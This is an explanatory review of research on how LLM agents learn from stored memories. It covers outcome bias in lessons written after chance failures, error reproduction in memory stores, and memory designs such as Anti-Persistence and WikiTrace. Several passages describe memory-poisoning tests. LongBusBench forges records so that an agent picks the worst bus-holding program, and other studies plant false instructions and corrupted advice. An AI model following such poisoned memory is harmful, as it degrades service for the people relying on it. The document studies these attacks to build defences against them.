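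An agent can learn from a failed run only if it works out what went wrong and then acts differently. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately, using 1,821 annotated runs of six kinds of task, including text-adventure games, household chores and shopping. Two language models annotated the failures, and a person resolved their disagreements about the most important ones.

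In the first test, a model reads a run, judges whether there is room for improvement, and identifies the steps that went wrong. It then receives the correct steps and has to explain the mistake. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 answered the first question correctly about 95% of the time, but passed all three stages on fewer than 30% of runs. The first question is a weak test because every run in the collection contains a failure.

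In the second test, an agent learns from a recorded run that contains a certain kind of mistake, and sometimes then from runs without it. The agent then takes over the same run or another one just before that kind of mistake occurs, and a program checks whether it repeats the mistake.

Huang and colleagues compare the two tests for mistakes made in a single step. When the model had passed all three stages, the agent avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% otherwise. Agents were therefore more likely to avoid a mistake that the model had explained correctly, but they still repeated more than half of these mistakes.

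Finding the right steps without the right explanation went with worse results. The model found the right steps in 745 cases, in which the agent avoided the mistake 34.6% of the time. These include the 363 cases with a correct explanation. For the other 382, the avoidance rate must have been

$$\frac{745 \times 0.346 - 363 \times 0.485}{382} \approx 21\%$$

When the model hadn't found the right steps, the rate was 39.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that locating a failure without understanding it may mislead an agent. But their figures combine six kinds of task. In the household tasks, Qwen3-32B was relatively good at finding the right steps, and agents rarely avoided the mistakes with any memory system. If many of the 382 cases were household tasks, the rate could be low even if the wrong explanations did no harm.

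Avoiding a known mistake doesn't necessarily help an agent finish its task, because the agent may do something equally useless instead. In BabyAI, a set of grid navigation tasks, agents that retrieved similar past runs avoided the mistake 40.5% of the time but won only 8.9% of their games. Agents using ReMem, a system that selects and reorganises memories, avoided it only 14.6% of the time but won 33.5% of their games.

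Huang and colleagues also conclude that agents forget early lessons as unrelated runs accumulate. In the text-adventure games, the avoidance rate for one memory system, EvoTest, fell from 48.1% with no unrelated runs to 16.7% with nine. But the rate for an agent with no memory also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, and forgetting can't explain that drop. The percentages suggest that there were only about 12 test cases with nine unrelated runs, so these cases may just have been harder.

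Lessons can also be too specific to help with another task. After one detective game, an agent noted that it should always go north from the Chief's office and that the restaurant was a deadly trap. When the failed run came from a different game, all six memory systems scored lower than the agent without memory, though the best trailed it by only about one point.

### Finding the evidence and not using it

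Agents can also fail to use evidence they have just gathered. In *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), an agent experiments on an invented organism whose genes affect one another. In some sessions, one gene or external signal is stuck in an abnormal state. The agent must name the fault before it can try to treat the organism, so it can't infer the fault from a treatment that worked.

Agents were much better at repairing organisms than at explaining what was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but scored only 0.55 out of 1 for its diagnoses. As in the *Reflexion* bedroom, an agent could succeed with a wrong diagnosis. In one session with an easier organism, Opus decided that gene G012 was stuck on and blocked it, which returned every measurement to normal, but the actual fault was that G018 was stuck off.

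Agents had the most trouble with signals that were stuck on, because these can have the same effects as a gene that is stuck on. An agent can tell them apart by activating the suspected signal, which should change nothing if the signal is already on. Gogleva and colleagues ran 56 sessions in which a signal was the true cause, using seven models on eight organisms. The agents performed this experiment in 36 sessions. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit for its diagnosis, and it received half a point for naming the right signal but the wrong kind of fault.

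If this result is right, collecting better evidence wouldn't be enough, because the agents mostly had the evidence they needed. Because they weren't acting on true experimental results, they would also look robust in a test that planted a false one.

However, the result needs confirmation. In November 2026, Gogleva and colleagues added a note that software faults had affected some of their results and that the fixed version may produce different scores. They had already corrected a scoring error that could give an agent two thirds of the credit for a treatment that changed nothing. Every model did almost equally badly on the stuck signals, and three simple non-LLM programs earned no credit. The models may share a weakness, but a fault in the simulation or its scoring could produce the same pattern.

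## Lessons drawn from lucky, unlucky or forged outcomes

Agents disregard many of their stored lessons, but some lessons change what they do next. These lessons can be wrong even if nobody made a mistake, because sound decisions sometimes fail by chance and poor ones sometimes succeed. A model that writes a lesson after every run may therefore advise against a sound decision or in favour of a poor one.

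People make a similar error when they judge each other's decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told students about a man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. This is called outcome bias, where the outcome affects someone's judgement of a decision even though it reveals nothing about how good the decision was.

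That experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found the effect again. Baron and Hershey also found it with simple gambles, such as a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when it paid off and at −6.5 when it didn't. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked after the first experiment said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven still showed the bias.

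### When an outcome is evidence

An outcome can still be a good reason to decide differently next time. In Baron and Hershey's example, if nobody knows how many cards in a deck are red, drawing a red one is evidence that there are many. People learn nothing from drawing a red card from an ordinary deck and putting it back, because they already know that half the cards are red.

An agent with a long record of a tool's results is close to the second situation. Suppose a tool has succeeded in 270 of its last 300 runs and then fails once. Its success rate changes from

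$$\frac{270}{300} = 90.0\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{270}{301} \approx 89.7\%$$

If the only other tool succeeds 60% of the time, the first tool is still a much better choice. It would have to fail another 149 times in a row for its average to fall to 60%. Long before that, anyone should suspect that the tool had broken and that its old average no longer applied.

People can misjudge a decision even when the outcome is informative. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked students whether they would let a classmate make choices for them. The classmate had drawn a card from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Switching made sense after a losing card, but a winning card was a reason to stay with the unknown deck. Yet of the 14 students who changed their minds after hearing that the classmate had won both draws, 13 became more willing to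 let the classmate decide. Of the 15 who changed their minds after hearing that the classmate had lost both, 12 became less willing.

### A lesson written after bad luck

Nakayashiki tested whether language models turn chance outcomes into misleading lessons. The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. It had four steps:

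1. A log gives the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80–93% of them and the worse one in 50–70%.
2. In a scripted earlier run, an agent reads the log and picks either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision). The script then assigns a success or a passing error.
3. A model reads this run and writes a lesson, following instructions from the ReasoningBank memory system. There is one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones.
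4. A fresh session of the same model receives the full log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item. It names the tool it would call first in the next run.

The model in the last step, the reader, could check any lesson against the log. These are the shares of readers that chose the worse tool when the earlier run had used the better one:

| Memory item | After a reported failure | After a reported success |
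|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant item | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Nakayashiki registered the main comparison before collecting the data. This comparison, the difference-in-differences calculated earlier, is the effect of a failure on readers of the matching lesson minus its effect on readers of the irrelevant item. The result is 11.2 points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

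The lesson written from the failure had almost no effect on readers who had just learned of a success. It changed readers' choices only when they had also been told of a failure. The lesson's advice may be responsible, or the lesson may work mainly by mentioning the failure a second time. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no reader received a memory item that only recorded the failure. Nakayashiki proposes adding such an item as the next control.

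Like the note about the mug on desk 1, some of the printed lessons are sensible but misleading when applied outside their scope. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool in the same run if the task still allows another action. The reader applied this advice at the start of the next run and chose the worse tool, which had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs, compared with 309 of 365 for the better one.

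Other lessons contain worse advice. After a node failure interrupted a software build, Grok 4.7 wrote that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check", and the reader of that lesson also switched to the worse tool. After a failed shipping request, Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that "One failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the tool with the better record.

### When is switching tools a mistake?

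In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson had an effect of 4.2 points in those situations (interval 3.1 to 5.3) and 18.1 points in the other half (16.0 to 20.3). The two halves contain different situations, so the difference may not be due to the statement, but it matters when interpreting the average effect.

If failures are independent, the last failure has no bearing on the next run. The better tool remains the best choice, and switching is a clear error. Without that statement, a failure could be a sign of a fault that is still there. Let x be the chance that whatever caused the failure will also make the next run fail. After a failure, a tool that normally succeeds 90% of the time then succeeds with probability

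$$(1 - x) \times 0.9$$

This is below 60% when x is more than one third, and switching to the 60% tool would then be right.

A chance that high seems hard to justify in this experiment, because the prompt listed both tools as operational and described the log as stable for months. But nothing in the log ruled it out, so Nakayashiki treats these choices as departures from the log rather than clear errors. About four fifths of the average effect comes from such situations, so the 11.2 points overstate how often the lessons caused a definite mistake.

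Even the statement about independence didn't always help. It appeared in the log for the backup task, and Qwen's reader cited independent failures as one of its reasons for switching.

### Differences among the eleven models

The effect also varied widely between models. It was 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max, 27.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16.6 for Mistral Large 4, 12.5 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and 10.5 for Grok 4.7. It was much smaller for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1). Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any condition in the main comparison, but with about 256 answers per condition, their true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 1.4%.

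Whether a lesson misleads its readers depends on how it relates the failure to future choices, so a search for lessons that name the worse tool would not have identified the models at risk. Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after chance failures, and readers of its lessons were never misled. Grok 4.7 never named it, but its readers chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time.

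Testing only with a planted false instruction would also have missed part of the problem. Nakayashiki gave readers a memory item with an instruction to call the worse tool first and no reason for doing so. This raised the rate of worse choices by more than 50 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, and by more than 20 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4. Kimi K3 never followed the instruction in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it only four times, yet lessons written after bad luck misled both models. Such lessons may be harder to dismiss than a bare instruction because they include reasons and appear to come from experience.

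The harm from such lessons depends on the tools' success rates. If these are 90% and 60%, choosing the worse tool lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points. An agent that does this 11.6% of the time after a failure loses about 3.5 points on average in the next run. Since the better tool fails only once in ten runs, the average loss across all runs is about a third of a point. At Qwen's rate of 39.1%, the loss is about 12 points after a failure and a little over one point overall. These estimates assume that the lesson does no harm after a success, as in the table above, and that the agent has only one lesson to read.

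### Lucky successes

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on readers' later choices. They chose that tool 0.4% of the time when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant item. In the main comparison, the effect was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Nakayashiki's registered conclusion is that the effect is below the preset threshold of 10 points.

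This puts a limit on one kind of harm but doesn't show that such lessons are safe. The comparison measures whether a lesson makes the agent's choice depend more on the outcome, so it would miss a lesson that did equal harm after both outcomes. Suppose lessons written from bad decisions led readers to the worse tool 20% of the time, whatever the outcome, while readers with an irrelevant item never chose it. The result would be

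$$(20 - 20) - (0 - 0) = 0$$

The actual rates were far lower than 20%, so nothing like this happened on average. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's readers chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases after a lucky success, compared with none for the irrelevant item. They could also see the log, which contained direct evidence against the worse tool, so an agent with only the lesson might be easier to mislead.

The instructions for writing lessons could help explain why bad luck did more damage than good luck. After a failed run, the model must consider why the run failed and suggest ways to prevent the failure, preferably "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This wording implies that the agent made a mistake, even if it made none. Another possible factor is that, in the scripted runs, the agent gives a reason when it picks the better tool but not when it picks the worse one. Nakayashiki mentions both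 possibilities but tested neither separately.

### Changing the instructions for writing lessons

Nakayashiki tried two revisions. The first adds a three-sentence note that asks the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second uses the same instruction after successes and failures, and tells the model to say so if nothing needs to change. These are the shares of readers that chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with the largest effects and for all eleven together:

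| Model | Original instruction | Added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

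The note clearly helped DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. For the other three, the change was small enough to be due to chance. Baron and Hershey had given their students a similar reminder to judge the quality of the thinking, but the students still rated lucky decisions more highly.

The single instruction helped every model in the table except Mistral. Either its common wording or its permission to change nothing could be responsible. That permission could also discourage useful learning, but the experiment couldn't show this because every failure was a temporary error and the better tool always remained better. A model that wrote "nothing needs to change" after every run would have scored almost perfectly, as would an agent that ignored every note in a test with only misleading ones. Testing for this risk would require including tools that have really broken.

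The experiment covers only one step in an agent's use of memory, since each reader had one lesson and read it once. Real agents may retrieve a wrong lesson many times or combine it with others.

### Making the worst program look best

Nakayashiki's readers could check their lessons against a true log. *LongBusBench* (Hu and Wang, 2026) removes that check by forging the records. Its agents manage simulated bus services based on real routes in China. When a bus runs late, more passengers are waiting at each stop, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the bus behind it catches up. Holding some buses at stops for up to 90 seconds can keep the gaps more even.

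Every 15 minutes, GPT-6 Luna chooses one of seven programs for holding buses on the route. One adds no holding, and the other six differ in how strongly they respond to uneven gaps between buses and how long they can hold a bus. The agent's memory contains each program's results from four practice days. A run lasts eight simulated hours. Conditions change after the first hour and return to the original ones after the fifth, and nobody tells the agent when these changes happen.

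Hu and Wang forged the records of the holding program with the worst practice results. They replaced its four records with those of the best program for the middle period and made the improvements 1.2 times as large. Compared with no holding, the program's real effect on average waiting times ranged from a 112-second cut to a 16-second increase, depending on the route. The forged records showed cuts of 125 to 1,390 seconds.

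The researchers tested two memory designs, with 48 runs each. Their own system, MEMBus, summarises each program's record on a card and lowers the card's score when queues grow much longer than predicted. It suspends the card when the score reaches zero, but the card can return if the queues match its prediction at two reviews in a row. The other design, modelled on *ExpeL*, supplies the same forged records and a matching written lesson, but has no rules for suspending them.

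The forgery did serious harm to both designs when it was there from the start. Compared with runs without it, waiting times over the first five hours rose by 39.6% with MEMBus and 30.6% with the *ExpeL*-style agent. In the last three hours, they were 48.6% and 72.3% higher. The table compares the two designs directly, and negative numbers mean shorter waits with MEMBus:

| Forgery introduced | Period | MEMBus compared with *ExpeL*-style agent | 95% interval |
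|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | First five hours | +3.1% | +1.0% to +4.9% |
| At the start | Whole day | −3.4% | −7.6% to +0.5% |
| After one hour | Last seven hours | −7.6% | −16.6% to +1.1% |
| After one hour | Last three hours | −19.6% | −32.4% to −6.8% |

MEMBus did better late in the day, but neither the whole-day nor the seven-hour difference is conclusive. Without any forged records, passengers on the same routes waited 6.2% less with MEMBus over the last seven hours, so most of its 7.6% advantage with forged records may not come from resisting them.

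### Why suspending the card was not enough

When the forgery was present from the start, the *ExpeL*-style agent chose the forged program in 99.6% of its reviews and MEMBus in 57%. MEMBus suspended the forged card in 43 of the 48 runs, typically about two hours into the day. It then still had to work out which program to use instead, and Hu and Wang attribute its longer waits in the middle period to trying other programs and switching between them.

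In 42 runs, the forged card later came back. It contained a good program's queue prediction, so switching to a good program could produce the queues it predicted. The system would then count the match as evidence for the card. This probably explains many of the returns. It also shows a weakness in MEMBus's test, since a card can predict the queues correctly while recommending a program that did not produce them.

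The rules worked better when the forgery appeared after one hour. MEMBus retired the forged card within three or four reviews in all 48 runs, and the card never returned. Even so, the agent chose the forged program in 45% of its reviews during the last three hours, compared with 92% for the *ExpeL*-style agent. In this setup, the cards for all seven programs stay visible, so the model may have kept reading the forged figures after the system stopped relying on them.

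Another experiment left the records intact and corrupted only the advice. MEMBus normally recommends the program with the best record, but Hu and Wang replaced that recommendation with the program that held buses the least. Five of seven models rejected the bad advice in about 85–100% of reviews, while the other two almost always followed it. One of the five, laguna-xs-2.1, followed only 32% of correct recommendations, so its rejection of the bad ones is weak evidence of good judgement. The other four followed every correct recommendation when conditions were stable.

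GPT-6 Luna, one of those four, overrode the bad recommendation in 91–95% of reviews, so it could evidently reject advice that conflicted with the records. Forged records, however, supported the bad choice, and the agent had to learn from the growing queues that something was wrong.

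## Errors that persist in memory, and checking lessons against their source

A wrong lesson can persist after attempts to remove it, because an agent's lessons shape what it does, and it later draws new lessons from records of what it did.

### A wrong rule about a lamp

Lee and colleagues report that a model using the *ExpeL* method wrongly concluded from several successful runs that the lamp task ends when the lamp is on and the object is next to it, whether on the desk or in the agent's hand. The agent actually has to hold the object, as one of those runs showed. The lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only on the eighth, when the agent picked up the pencil. An agent that later read the rule turned on a lamp beside a vase, left the vase on the desk, declared the task finished and failed. Without memory, the same model had solved this task in all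 three attempts.

The error went no further in that experiment, because the researchers fix the memory before testing. In a system that keeps learning, it might continue like this (the steps are invented):

1. The system stores the failed run. A model reads it, still assumes that the vase can stay on the desk, and decides that the vase was too far from the lamp.
2. The next agent turns on the lamp and picks up the vase to move it closer. It is now holding the vase under a lit lamp, so the task ends in success.
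3. A model reads this run and credits the success to the new position. The lesson about distance now has a success behind it.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction:

$$s_{\text{old}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{new}}$$

An old lesson influences a run, and a model then writes a new lesson from records that include that run. This process differs from error propagation, in which an existing error affects what an agent does but doesn't have to appear in a new lesson.

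### Why deleting the rule may not be enough

Deleting the original rule after the third step would still leave two runs and a newer lesson. The runs contain the agent's mistaken thoughts, which a model may read again. The error may not survive, though, because the system may never retrieve those runs, or a model may interpret them correctly.

Wang and colleagues divide the risk into three parts. Let q be the chance that the records a model reads include a run made with a bad lesson in the context, α the chance that the model then writes a bad lesson, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance of all three is

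$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, this comes to 10% each time a model writes a lesson. Deleting the old lesson protects future runs, but it doesn't change the runs already in the store.

Existing memory systems rarely trace an error to everything derived from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them by deleting, correcting or replacing a source, such as a tool's stored output. Afterwards, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent. The researchers' own system first withdraws all items derived from the source, which reduces that share to zero by design. It then tries to rebuild them, and restored between 5% and 45% of those it classed as repairable.

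This requires a complete record of which item came from which. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that systems often destroy that record when they merge old notes into summaries. Someone also has to know which source was wrong, and nobody had noticed a problem with the rule about the vase.

A flawed lesson can affect many tasks until someone notices it. In *Hippo* (2026), a web agent learned to answer "N/A" if none of a user's software repositories had more than 100 stars. Agents on three related tasks retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A", although suitable repositories existed. All 24 attempts failed. The lesson apparently gave agents no reliable way to check the stars, though it wasn't false. A later version explained how to sort and check the repositories, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The system had changed in two ways by then, so the comparison doesn't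 show which change helped.

Removing every mention of an error from an agent's memory can improve its performance. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with one file for general knowledge and another for events. One agent recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief from both files, and the agent built significantly taller towers in five runs with the edited files than in five with the originals. Because they edited both files, the experiment doesn't show whether the record of events alone would have sustained the belief.

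Agents can also correct themselves. Another agent on the island had recorded that a rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from higher up and succeeded. It then discovered that the rock creates new blocks if it hits hard enough.

### Old lessons in front of the writer

An old lesson can distort a new one even without a run in between, if the model that writes lessons can see the old ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which a solver works out how to transform a grid of colours. GPT-5.4 updated its memory after every puzzle and always had the correct solution, so failed attempts couldn't explain bad lessons. These are its scores after 400 updates:

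| How the system updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adds lessons and rewrites old ones | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with old ones visible to the writer | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons, with old ones hidden from the writer | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved examples and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons from the model that writes new ones raised accuracy from 50% to 70%. This is good controlled evidence that earlier lessons make later ones worse, but a model that sees a long list of lessons may also add fewer new ones, which could explain some of the difference.

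The paper's most striking result is less secure. GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of 19 puzzles after ten rounds of memory updates, though it had solved all of them without memory. As in other tests on previously solved tasks, some puzzles probably made it into the set because the model had solved them by luck. On a larger set of 33 puzzles that it had solved at least once in ten runs, the model solved an average of 58.5% per run without memory. With memory, it solved 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% is the safest evidence of damage, because both figures come from agents with memory.

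Zhang and colleagues also let stronger agents manage their own memory. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Some decline from a peak is normal, since the peak is the highest of several scores that vary partly by chance, but DeepSeek also ended 10 points below its score without memory.

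### Four designs over ten rounds

If stored lessons cause such problems, an agent might do better to store only its runs. Wang and colleagues compare four designs. One stores past runs, one stores lessons, and one stores both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, stores runs, writes advice from them when a new task arrives, and discards the advice afterwards.

They tested the designs on ALFWorld, on the online shopping tasks of WebShop and on the school experiments of ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, an agent practised on 50 tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on other tasks. The table gives the percentage of those tasks solved after the last round, averaged over three repetitions:

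| Model and tasks | No memory | *ExpeL* | Runs | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
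| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Memory usually helped. Agents with stored lessons beat agents without memory in all nine settings, though sometimes by only two or three points. *ExpeL* did the clearest harm, cutting Llama's success on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%, but it raised Qwen's from 70.4% to 88%. A weaker model may write worse lessons or be worse at judging when they apply.

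The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* fits the comparison between designs better. Agents with both runs and lessons did worse than agents with runs alone in seven of the nine settings. Wrong lessons could be responsible, but the designs have the same context limit, so lessons may also have displaced useful runs. On ScienceWorld, Llama with both kinds of memory averaged 1.15 model calls per task, so most of its attempts must have ended almost immediately. It seems more likely that the agent gave up than that it followed wrong lessons to the end of the task.

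### Advice for one task

Anti-Persistence can use past runs in four ways. It can show them to the agent as they are, extract action patterns from successes, draw up a general strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures. To choose among these modes, it looks up the results of similar tasks and gives each mode μ the score

$$\hat r_\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term is the mode's average reward on the similar tasks, with a small deduction for any extra model call. The second is a bonus for modes with few trials. N is the number of similar tasks, and n is the number of those that used the mode. In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Warnings have an average reward of 0.65 and were used on two of the ten similar tasks. With c = 0.5, their score is 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four.

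A model then reads three failed runs. One agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, another put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The model writes a warning about each mistake. The agent heats the egg, and the system deletes the warnings but keeps the new run.

This design had the highest score in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored runs. It scored below Reflexion on ALFWorld with Gemma (97.3% against 98.0%) and below the combination of runs and lessons on ScienceWorld with Gemma (54.1% against 56.3%). Both gaps are small and could be due to chance.

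The comparison with stored runs can't show that the benefit comes from discarding advice, because Anti-Persistence also writes advice and chooses between modes. A separate experiment used the same procedure but either discarded the advice or saved it for later tasks. On ALFWorld, Llama scored 54.7% when the advice was discarded and 26.7% when it was saved, while Qwen scored 96.0% and 92.7%. On WebShop, the gains from discarding it were 12.3 and 6.7 points. This is better evidence against storing the advice, at least in this form. But a model wrote each piece of advice for one task, so some of it was bound to fit later tasks badly even if it contained no errors.

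The results also depend on the settings. Wang and colleagues varied how many past runs and past results the system retrieves and how quickly old results lose weight. With Qwen on WebShop, all eight alternatives scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for plain stored runs. Only the default settings beat plain stored runs, at 54.0%. If the researchers chose any of those defaults after seeing scores on the test tasks, the 54.0% would exaggerate the design's advantage.

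### Do errors reproduce themselves?

The evidence for error reproduction is mainly correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one, by as much as 55 points for Llama on ALFWorld.

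Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any error passing from one lesson to the next. If a sound lesson concerns a hard type of task, agents that retrieve it will often fail, so it will receive a flag. New lessons from those runs will probably concern the same type of task and receive flags for the same reason. The researchers acknowledge this problem and don't report how many lessons were in each group.

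In the first of two controlled studies in the appendices, Qwen attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It succeeded on 23% without written skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with skills that contained a wrong rule. The wrong rules removed the benefit of having skills, but the three-point difference between flawed skills and no skills is about one task.

In the second study, GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before the system stored them. Screening raised the WebShop score of the lessons-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened lessons permanently to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%, so even lessons that passed the check could do harm. In both studies the skills or lessons under test were fixed, so neither shows an error leading to a new lesson.

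To test whether an error still affects an agent's lessons after it is deleted, researchers could plant a known error, delete it after one round, and compare the agent's later lessons with those of an agent that never had it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for stored facts and shows that information can survive in a summary after the system deletes the original record. It doesn't test whether that information goes on to affect the agent's actions and, through them, new lessons.

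### Stored runs can mislead too

An agent that stores only records of its past runs can't be misled by old lessons, but it can still repeat old mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store past tasks and the answers they gave, with no lessons. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer.

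One of these agents predicts a path for a car. It succeeded 40.5% of the time with a fixed store of correct examples, but only 32.5% when it added every answer it produced to the store. When it added only answers close to the known correct path, it succeeded 50.9% of the time. When a language model chose which answers to keep, the rate was 37.0%, which is worse than adding nothing. But on questions about health records, filtering with a language model raised accuracy from 16.9% to 31.4%.

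To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved driving examples the same but replaced the agent's answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and for the agent that stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time. Errors can therefore build up in stored runs even when the agent writes no lessons.

These driving records contain a situation and a predicted path, with nothing to show that the path was wrong. Records of household tasks are more informative because they include the environment's responses. A reader can see, for example, that turning on the lamp beside the pencil did not end the task, whatever the agent thought.

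### Links from a lesson to its run

WikiTrace, a memory system by Lee and colleagues, keeps lessons but lets the agent check them against such replies. After each practice run, a model writes a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons. Each lesson states what to do and when, and links to the summary and the complete run. The system never merges or rewrites lessons, so every link remains valid.

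An agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its context. The agent is prompted to open a lesson's source if the lesson is vague, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and used it.

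The researchers' judge model also sorted by cause the 355 failures on tasks that the agent reliably solved without memory. They came from five memory systems, including WikiTrace:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lesson | 70 (20%) | The vase can stay on the desk |
| Sound lesson, wrong task | 41 (12%) | The agent texts a reply that nobody asked for |
| Sound lesson, misused | 45 (13%) | A limit on changing items in an order leads the agent to assume that it can change the address repeatedly |
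| Better lesson missed | 28 (8%) | The agent reads one page of contacts and misses a friend, despite a rule about reading every page |
| No link to memory | 171 (48%) | The agent adds money to an account without being asked |

The first four causes account for 52% of the failures. Checking a lesson's source is most likely to help with the first two, which make up 31%. An agent that misreads a correct rule may also misread the run behind it.

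### What the rerun figure implies

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. The three older memory methods averaged between 80.3% and 81.7%. Regression, the rate of failure on tasks the agent had mostly solved without memory, was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links.

A rerun without memory had a Regression of 9.7%. So the agent with lessons alone failed fewer of these tasks than an agent with no lessons at all. The 6.5% therefore can't be read as the share of tasks that memory spoiled. Memory might, for instance, prevent failures on 6% of the tasks and cause new ones on 2.8%:

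$$9.7 - 6.0 + 2.8 = 6.5$$

It might also prevent 4% and cause 0.8%, with the same result. Similarly, the fall to 4.5% could mean that links prevented harm from bad lessons, or that they made the agent more reliable in general. The judge's labels at least partly support the first explanation, since wrong or misapplied lessons caused 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with links.

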